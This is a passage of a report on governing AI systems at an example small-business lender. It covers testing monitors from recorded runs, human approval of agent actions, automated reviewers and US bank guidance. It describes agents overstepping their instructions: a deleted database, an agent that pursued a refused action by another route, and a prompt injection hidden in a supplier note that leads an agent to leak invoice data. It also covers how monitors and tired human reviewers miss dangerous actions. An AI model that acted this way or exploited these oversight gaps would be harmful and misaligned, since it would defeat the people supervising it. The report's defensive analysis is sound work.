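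Staff can't report changes they don't know about, so software has to detect some of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning each agent's configuration and storing the base model's version and a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes whenever the text does. If the provider changes the base model, their procedure suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. A lender with a pinned version and 60 days' notice can run those tests before the switch and avoid the interruption.

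*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) shows how far a company can assess a change from records of earlier runs. Suppose the lender wants to add a monitor that scores each action for risk and ends the run if the score is too high. Staff can replay old runs against the new rule. The recorded result still holds for any run in which no score crosses the threshold. If a score does cross it, the run would have ended at that point, and the lender only has to decide how to count the unfinished application.

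Records of past runs are less informative when a monitor blocks an action and lets the agent try something else, because they don't show what the agent would have tried. Zhao and colleagues tested two such monitors on 7,200 recorded runs in a sandbox where an agent carried out computer commands. A monitor was acceptable if no more than 25% of runs broke the sandbox's rules and at least 37% completed the task. The records alone weren't enough to determine whether either monitor was acceptable, so the researchers restarted only the blocked runs from saved copies of the sandbox.

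| Share of runs that broke the rules | Stricter limit on what the records show | After restarting blocked runs | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Between 24.4% and 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Monitor 2 | Between 10.0% and 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Like the live test, the restarts led to rejecting the first monitor and accepting the second. With the records already available, the restarts needed about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

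The records must show when each harmful action happened, as well as whether one happened. If the lender knows only that a run contained a mistaken payment, it can't tell whether a monitor would have ended the run before the money left. In one test of a monitor that ended runs, the researchers could rule out harm rates above 6.4% when they used this timing, but only those above 15.9% when they left it out.

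A new base model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so the old records were no help in testing it and the researchers would have had to start from scratch. These experiments used fairly small open models, but the lender should expect the same difficulty whenever a new model chooses different steps.

### The three versions of the lender's system

The table applies the procedure to all three versions. Each column adds to the one on its left.

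| | Scorecard | Extractor and scorecard | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender lists | Inputs, weights, cut-off | Base model and version, prompt, schema, conversion code, document types | Tools, permissions, payment limits, stored notes, outside registers |
| What it tests | Ranking and calibration on past loans | Extracted fields against checked files; decisions with checked and extracted fields | Complete runs in a copy of the systems; hidden instructions; limits in the payment software |
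| What can fail | Typing errors, drift, a badly chosen target | Missing, invented or misattributed figures; a change in error rates | Skipped steps, false letters, leaked files, mistaken payments |
| Who can change its behaviour | Credit department | Provider, anyone who edits the prompt or code | IT staff who grant access, operators of outside tools, applicants who hide instructions in documents |

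The last row shows why a yearly review may be enough for the scorecard but not for the agent. The scorecard's formula stays the same until the lender changes it. A provider can change how the agent behaves in every run, and an applicant may be able to change how it behaves in a single run.

### Whether simple tools need this much work

A chatbot that an employee uses to reword internal emails doesn't need a system drawing and five rounds of tests, and tiering allows for that. The Federal Reserve's guidance already treats immaterial models this lightly, and the same approach works for tools outside its scope.

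The email tool needs one line in the lender's inventory, giving its name, its owner and the conditions that keep it in the lowest tier, such as "internal text only, no customer data, a person sends the message". The customer-message sorter needs about a page, a set of test messages and regular samples, because a wrong label can delay help for a struggling business. Only the agent and the pipeline that feeds credit decisions need all five steps in full.

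Suppose the lender has 40 uses of AI and a full assessment takes ten working days. Assessing all 40 fully would take 400 working days. If 30 need only a one-line entry that takes 15 minutes to write, seven need a day each and three need the full ten days, the total is about 38 working days. This mix is plausible, given that British financial firms in 2024 rated most of their foundation-model uses as low materiality.

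Liu and colleagues consider a stronger version of the objection, that strict tiers could discourage useful but risky tools. They mention software that listens to medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service, which has high-risk features but has made clinics more efficient. They answer that early warnings help developers build in safeguards, and that a tool's harmless features shouldn't offset a dangerous one. That is a good argument against averaging scores, but it doesn't justify a top tier so broad that staff can't tell which systems need attention first.

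The greater danger with simple tools is that they gain new functions while their entries stay the same. If someone connects the email tool to customers' accounts or gives it a "send" button, it no longer meets the conditions in its entry, and the lender has to assess it again. People who want a tool have a reason to call it harmless, so someone else should check a sample of the low risk ratings.

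### How the proposals hold up against real incidents

None of the main proposals has been shown to identify real incidents in advance. The MIT map is based on interviews. IBM attaches public examples to many of the risks it lists, and Liu and colleagues used known attacks to design their additions for coding assistants, but choosing examples doesn't test whether a list of risks is complete. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no such test, and Narayanan and Nagaraj offer only a simulation. Zhao and colleagues come closest, because they compared their predictions with live runs, but those runs took place in sandboxes. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 taxonomy of risks from AI systems' identities and permissions, also relies on severity ratings that its creators have not checked against large-scale incident data.

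Researchers who have compared lists with incidents have found gaps in the lists. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) compared an existing taxonomy of safeguards with 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, and had to add four categories and nine subcategories.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. The researchers could place all 451 records about software agents in at least one category of a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. This only weakly supports the list, because its categories are broad and overlap, and the researchers wrote rules to fit the records to them. The registry also can't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how many runs succeed.

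The records are more useful for finding out what a company forgot to test. In 92 of them, the agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for prompt injection, involve an attacker. A lender that tested its agent only with InjecAgent would learn nothing about failures without one, such as the deleted database at Replit. It could instead pick 20 records involving tools like its own and check whether its list of risks already contains each failure. If five are missing, staff should look again at the boundaries where those failures occurred.

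Incident researchers have also struggled to use one classification consistently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) noted that nobody had applied any existing taxonomy across the full AI Incident Database. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, have since used language models to sort 9,001 incidents from three databases into the 24 risk types of MIT's AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 of those incidents, the researchers could compare the incident with the risks the company had disclosed to US investors before and after it.

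Half of those incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. The study used a generous standard, under which a general sentence about the company's AI could count as disclosure. But US companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a company may have known about a risk and left it out. The study measures what companies tell investors, which is only a rough guide to what their risk staff have identified.

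### What British companies report

Annual reports in Britain show a similar gap between mentioning AI risk and describing it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described a specific way for harm to occur and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

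By this standard, it would be substantive to state that the extractor can invent missing figures and that staff therefore check 300 files each quarter, but not to state only that "AI may affect our lending decisions." Most of the reports that mentioned AI risk fell between these two examples. They named an area such as regulation or cybersecurity but did not explain what could happen or what the company was doing about it.

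The 4.3% probably understates how many reports contain any detail. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common rating among its risk passages, so one detailed paragraph among three vague ones didn't count. The 41.2% may be slightly too high, because in a check against 474 passages labelled by a person, 18% of the passages the model tagged as risk were something else. Neither error is likely to account for the gap of almost 37 percentage points.

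Companies may also have detailed assessments that they don't publish, since specific statements can create legal liability or help competitors. Low disclosure therefore doesn't prove that companies have failed to identify their risks, but outsiders can't use annual reports to check. They can learn even less from the reports about actual failures. Among all 9,821 reports, a manual review found descriptions of real incidents caused by AI in only four.

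## What human reviewers can still check

Many companies handle the remaining risks by having a person approve what the system proposes. How much that person can catch depends on what there is to check, and the loan officer checks something different in each version of the lender's system.

The scorecard gives the officer one number with a known error record. Of the 150 past businesses that scored 25% or more, 90 repaid, so the officer knows that many refusals are mistakes but not which ones. The officer can improve on the score only by knowing something it leaves out. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks handle this for consumer loans. Software marks each application green, yellow or red, and a risk analyst reassesses the yellow ones. Staff can also overrule the system. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before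 his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. This discretion can also hurt applicants, as when a credit department turns a business down because another firm in its industry once defaulted.

The officer checks the extractor's three figures against the documents. This is easier in one way, because each figure has a right answer that the officer can find through a source link. But if the extractor gets 99% of fields right, only about one file in 33 contains an error, and the officer has to check every file with the same care even though most are correct.

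With the agent, the officer has to judge the whole sequence of actions, some of which can't be undone, and not just the next one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen how the agent made the file.

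Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
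| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped reviewers, but the further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions in a test where half of all actions were unsafe. A loan officer who sees one unsafe action in a hundred would probably be less alert.

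### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem gets worse the longer people work with agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and the person supervising it usually has their own work to do, so they start approving by habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep that person's skills sharp, so after a while they know too little to spot a mistake even when they look. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases but without the practice they need to handle them.

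Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers use approvals as a training signal, tired reviewers reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, and such summaries make careful review even less likely.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. It cites related findings about chatbots that flatter their users, but no measurement of the feedback loop itself. Some of its evidence on attention is developers' own accounts of how dull the work has become. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Interviews like these can show which shortcuts people take, but not how many errors get through as a result. The experiments are more useful for that.

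### Following wrong advice

The best-supported step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical studies. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

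These figures overstate the danger in a working clinic, where systems are wrong far less often and a mistake has consequences, but they do show that expertise is only partial protection. Training may not be enough either. In another trial, wrong suggestions from a language model misled physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so how much the course helped is unknown.

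A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when working without AI, but 39% when an AI system had failed to mark them. A loan officer might similarly skip fields that the lender's software hasn't flagged.

People can still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, mammogram readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. AI support also cut the reading work by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such help works best where people can check it easily, for example by looking at the marked spot on an image. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to give reviewers source links for the extractor's figures rather than a written argument for them.

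The study closest to lending is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some participants got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had, but participants were equally likely to follow either.

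The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random between two applicants. Their overrides didn't target discriminatory advice, and some participants overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. A lender therefore can't count on loan officers to correct an extractor that reads one group's bank statements badly. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and the study also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

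### Approving by habit

The best usage data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by August users accepted 97%, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

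A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when asked about something they care about.

In a more informative test, described in the August article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation, since about five out of six testers missed the command even when they were fresh. Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had little reason to care, because the projects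 weren't their own. Developers guarding their own live database would presumably do better, though nobody has published a comparable test of them.

User review fails partly because approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval works, since people rarely report cases where it prevented a mistake.

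*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval of an agent's requests as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. Refusing can also be discouraging. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and it was unclear whether the refusals had had any effect.

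### Losing the skill

Evidence that people lose the underlying skill is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared two three-month periods, and the patients or the season may have differed.

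A Norwegian trial found no such decline. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for some loss of skill, but not for one as large as the Polish estimate. The trial used a different measure, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

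The doctors in both studies kept performing the procedure themselves. A loan officer whose agent reads every bank statement might go months without reading one, which is closer to what worries Mitchell and colleagues. They propose having people regularly do the task without AI. The lender could give each officer a few complete files a month to process by hand. The results could also serve as checked files for testing the extractor.

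### What a random sample can show

A company that can't review every run can review a random sample. If a share p of runs contains an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

For a large lender with 10,000 runs a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 bad runs daily. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the runs they check. If they notice half, the same clean sample shows only that the rate is below 2%. If they notice 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, it shows only that the rate is below about 7%.

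Reviewing more runs soon requires a large staff. Checking 5% of 10,000 daily runs at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for 11 people. A 5% sample also misses, on average, 95% of rare, serious errors. If one run a day pays a large loan into the wrong account, reviewers will see one such payment every 20 days on average.

The large lender can use the same 83 hours better by reviewing more of the runs where an error would do the most harm. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs involve a payment above $25,000. Reviewing all 200 takes 33 hours. The remaining 50 hours are enough to review 300 random runs from the other 9,800, so the lender still learns about those too.

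If reviewers check every large payment but only a sample of the other runs, they have to weight the results. Suppose they find four errors among all 200 large payments and three in a sample of 300 from the other 9,800 runs. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 7 in 500, or 1.4%. But the three errors in the sample represent about 98 in the 9,800 runs, so the weighted estimate is 102 in 10,000, or about 1%.

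The random part is still necessary because staff can choose consequential runs only by criteria they have already thought of. They can easily pick out a payment above $25,000, but would find it hard to spot a false note in the agent's memory that will distort next month's applications.

### Asking less often

A reviewer can't stop a payment after it has been made, so the actions that could do the most harm need approval beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends only the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

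In the bakery's seven-step run, reading the documents and checking the register would go through automatically. Software would block a payment to an unverified account. The loan officer would see one request, just before the approval letter. With about 50 applications each working day, the officer would make 50 decisions instead of 350 and could spend several minutes on each. The request should show the score, the three figures with links to their sources, and the fact that the letter commits the lender to $50,000. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

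Rules reduce reviewers' work only if they decide some cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

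The share of overreaching actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower with the rules than with separate approvals. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved the actions when prompted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The lender would do better to have the credit department decide in advance what the agent may never do than to leave that decision to an officer with a customer waiting.

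Fixed limits on amounts and permissions work as well on the thousandth run as on the first. But a limit of $50,000 per loan doesn't prevent a bad $40,000 loan, so someone still has to check whether the decision was right.

For that check, reviewers need a log that lets them reconstruct the run. The software that executes the tool calls should produce this log, because an agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Hossain and colleagues' system also records which data each file came from, so it can connect the raw invoice rows with the attachment. In a test without people, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

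A good log also helps with repairs. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Some had collected plenty of test results but couldn't improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model was causing the problem. If the lender stores the retrieved documents, the extracted values and the version of each component, it can rerun the steps one at a time until the error appears.

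### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every log, and on some tasks it agrees well with people. In Yan's study, three people labelled 120 software tools by capability. A language model matched their consensus on the main action for 95.8% of the tools, but on the sensitivity of the data for only 85.7%. Labelling a tool is easier than deciding whether a particular use of it is acceptable, so agreement on acceptability is probably no higher.

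Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%. It did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

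It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions, but false alarms can still outnumber correct ones when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. Only one flag in six would be correct, but a person can properly check 48 flags and can't properly check 10,000 actions. About two dangerous actions would still go unflagged.

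Human review adds much to a model's checks only if people catch what the model misses, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they rarely do. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the model blocked (about 15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (about 5%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive people might add more.

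As with the agent's other checks, a reviewing model is likely to share more of the agent's errors if it has the same base model or reads the same documents. A hidden instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead such a reviewer, so the lender needs a reviewer that uses a different model or different evidence.

People may also rely too heavily on the reviewing model. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant. The share of their attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when AI agents helped, but they often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change. To reduce anchoring, the lender could ask officers to record their own decision before they see the model's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

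### Whether the pessimists are right

The strongest evidence for pessimism about human review comes from coding agents, which may ask for hundreds of approvals a day, but most companies' agents aren't like that. In the Berkeley study, most agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and few British financial firms give agents broad autonomy. A reviewer can follow a run of five steps in a fixed order. Spending ten minutes on each of the small lender's 1,000 monthly applications would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend bounded autonomy, so their argument is mostly against how people use agents now, and much less against human review itself.

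Even when runs are short, an officer who approves 50 good applications in a row can start approving out of habit, just as a programmer does. Other work may also move toward the longer runs seen in coding, since Anthropic made automated review the default in August 2026 partly so that agents could run for longer.

People may adapt to supervising agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve individual steps less often but interrupt the agent more often, so they still seem to be supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that adaptation will be enough, because agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

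The lender can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. It might slip 20 altered files a month into the officers' queue, with software blocking any resulting letter or payment. If officers catch 45 of the 60 files planted in a quarter, their catch rate is about 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use them to rate staff. Officers who expect to be rated this way would have good reason to refuse anything doubtful, so the lender should also count how many sound applications they turn down.

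## How regulators treat the three kinds of system

American bank regulators wrote their guidance on models for systems like the lender's scorecard. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that excludes language models and agents, and in November one of the regulators published a separate document on those systems. If a bank runs an extractor, a scorecard and an agent on the same loan application, different parts of its pipeline fall under different documents.

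### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance established the inventory and validation routine that banks still follow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. SR 11-7 divided a model into three parts: one that delivers data and assumptions, one that turns them into estimates, and one that turns the estimates into information managers can use. A bank could easily have treated the lender's extractor as the first part of the scorecard.

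On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives national banks the same guidance and withdraws the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

SR 26-2 puts less pressure on banks. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. The small-business lender is far below that threshold. If it approves 850 of its 1,000 monthly applications at $50,000 each, it lends about $510 million a year, and would need almost 59 years to reach $30 billion in loans even if borrowers repaid nothing.

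SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

### One pipeline, partly in scope

Suppose the extractor again mistakes the bakery's monthly income for its annual income, and an agent sends a refusal. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the extractor or the agent.

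The guidance lists the quality of a model's inputs among the factors that determine its inherent risk, and it includes a critical assessment of inputs in model testing. On that reading, validating the scorecard requires finding out how often the extractor gets a field wrong. A validator who took the three fields as given would miss those errors and conclude that the scorecard had worked perfectly.

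The text better supports the second reading, because the guidance applies its principles to products that banks buy, including data, parameter values and complete models. If the lender bought the bakery's three figures from a data company, sound practice would include validating them, even if the company had produced them with a language model. It would be strange if figures from the lender's own extractor needed less checking.

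Even so, this covers only the extractor's error rate, not its prompt or base model. If a provider's update makes the extractor produce more false warning flags, outcomes analysis would eventually show that the scorecard overestimates the risk of flagged businesses. The guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when this happens, but the cause would lie in the extractor, which the guidance does not cover.

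The exclusion also creates an odd incentive. If the lender replaced its scorecard with a language model to estimate the probability of default, the result would still be a quantitative estimate and just as important to the business. But the guidance would no longer apply, because the method would be generative. The boundary is also unclear because the guidance doesn't define "generative". Researchers already disagree about how to classify a BERT model with a classification layer, and two banks could reasonably classify the same one differently.

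The exclusion probably matters less in practice than on paper. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, describes examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and asking about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches". The examiners relied on existing rules for model risk, third parties and consumer protection. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from the same month, advised banks to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote".

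The agencies promised in April to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request for information as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

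### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, on 4 November 2026. The title uses the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, which comes from an executive order. In the bulletin, the term includes an office tool that answers employees' questions. The accompanying framework groups sixteen components, such as data governance, vendor risk and testing, under six pillars (OCC, 2026).

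| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Example for the lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may request documents but not change the size of a loan |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | A false refusal or a mistaken payment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Limits in the payment software |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The loan officer and the owner of the whole system |
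| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff cancel the agent's permissions and process files by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Test runs, logs and planted errors |

Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying systems by those consequences, how much agency the bank gives them and how much human oversight they have, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

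The OCC's framework has four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists the OCC's examples, and the table compares them with the lender's systems.

| Tier | Typical features | OCC examples | Closest system at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with some autonomy, has a high impact and is hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions | Agent that approves and pays out loans |
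| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates | Agent that asks applicants for missing documents |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person has to approve | Document summaries for credit memos | Summary of one file for a loan officer |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools | Tool that rewords internal emails |

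Although the extractor is harder to place, it belongs in Tier 2 with AI-assisted underwriting. It only reads documents, like the summary tool in Tier 3, but its figures go straight into the score, whereas a loan officer reads the summary before deciding. Tier 3 is also for systems that handle data of limited sensitivity, and the extractor reads tax returns. Another bank could place it differently, because the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to the tiers, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

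The OCC's framework still divides the pipeline between two sets of guidance. Its first footnote applies the April principles to non-generative systems and describes the new framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. But the OCC also suggests that examiners use the framework to trace how AI risk moves between risk categories. An examiner could therefore do what a hybrid pipeline requires and follow the bakery's misread income from the extractor into the scorecard and the refusal letter.

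Banks can keep much of their validation routine. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), model risk principles may still be useful for generative systems if the bank adapts the scope, frequency and independence of its checks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a single validation before first use may not be enough when outputs vary between runs or a vendor changes the model.

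The OCC is stricter about purpose than about accuracy. An action outside a system's approved purpose can count as a control failure even if the result is reasonable. If the lender's agent offered the bakery a larger loan unprompted, that would be a failure even if the bakery could comfortably repay. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC suggests stating such boundaries in terms a bank can test. For example, a bank could write "may email applicants to request a missing document" instead of "assists with loan processing", which is too vague to test.

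The OCC also wants human reviewers to do more than click to approve. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists what a reviewer needs: expertise, information, authority, and the ability to reject or stop an action. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. Planting errors on purpose and measuring how many the reviewers catch would give more convincing evidence.

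For lending, one rating factor is whether staff can trace an output to a reason good enough for the notice sent to a refused applicant. This favours a pipeline in which the scorecard determines the outcome. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) stresses the danger that a chatbot invents a fee or an interest rate. After such an error, a bank may have to find every affected customer, which it can do only if it has kept the chatbot's answers.

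### How much force the framework has

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. Under standards in force at the OCC and FDIC since 2 November 2026, the examiner can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring.

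If an examiner learned that the lender's extractor invents figures in 3% of test files, that alone wouldn't justify a formal demand. A demand could be justified if the lender then broke credit law by sending refusal notices with false reasons. Applicants might therefore have to be harmed by the error before an examiner could require a repair, unless the error also put the bank's finances at risk. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers.

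The framework also applies to a minority of banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, those agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, and a state-chartered lender would deal mainly with those. Their topics are likely to overlap with the framework's, because the agencies have similar concerns. In October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that all three federal regulators were asking banks how they limit agents, audit the agents' decisions and shut them down.

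### Two tracks in Europe, and a voluntary framework in Singapore

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. Both can apply to the same product.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons. This covers the bakery's owner as a sole trader, but probably not the bakery if it is a limited company. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, and monitor the system in use. These duties apply whether or not the system is generative. A scorecard and a language model that score the same sole trader fall into the same category, provided the scorecard's formula counts as AI under the Act.

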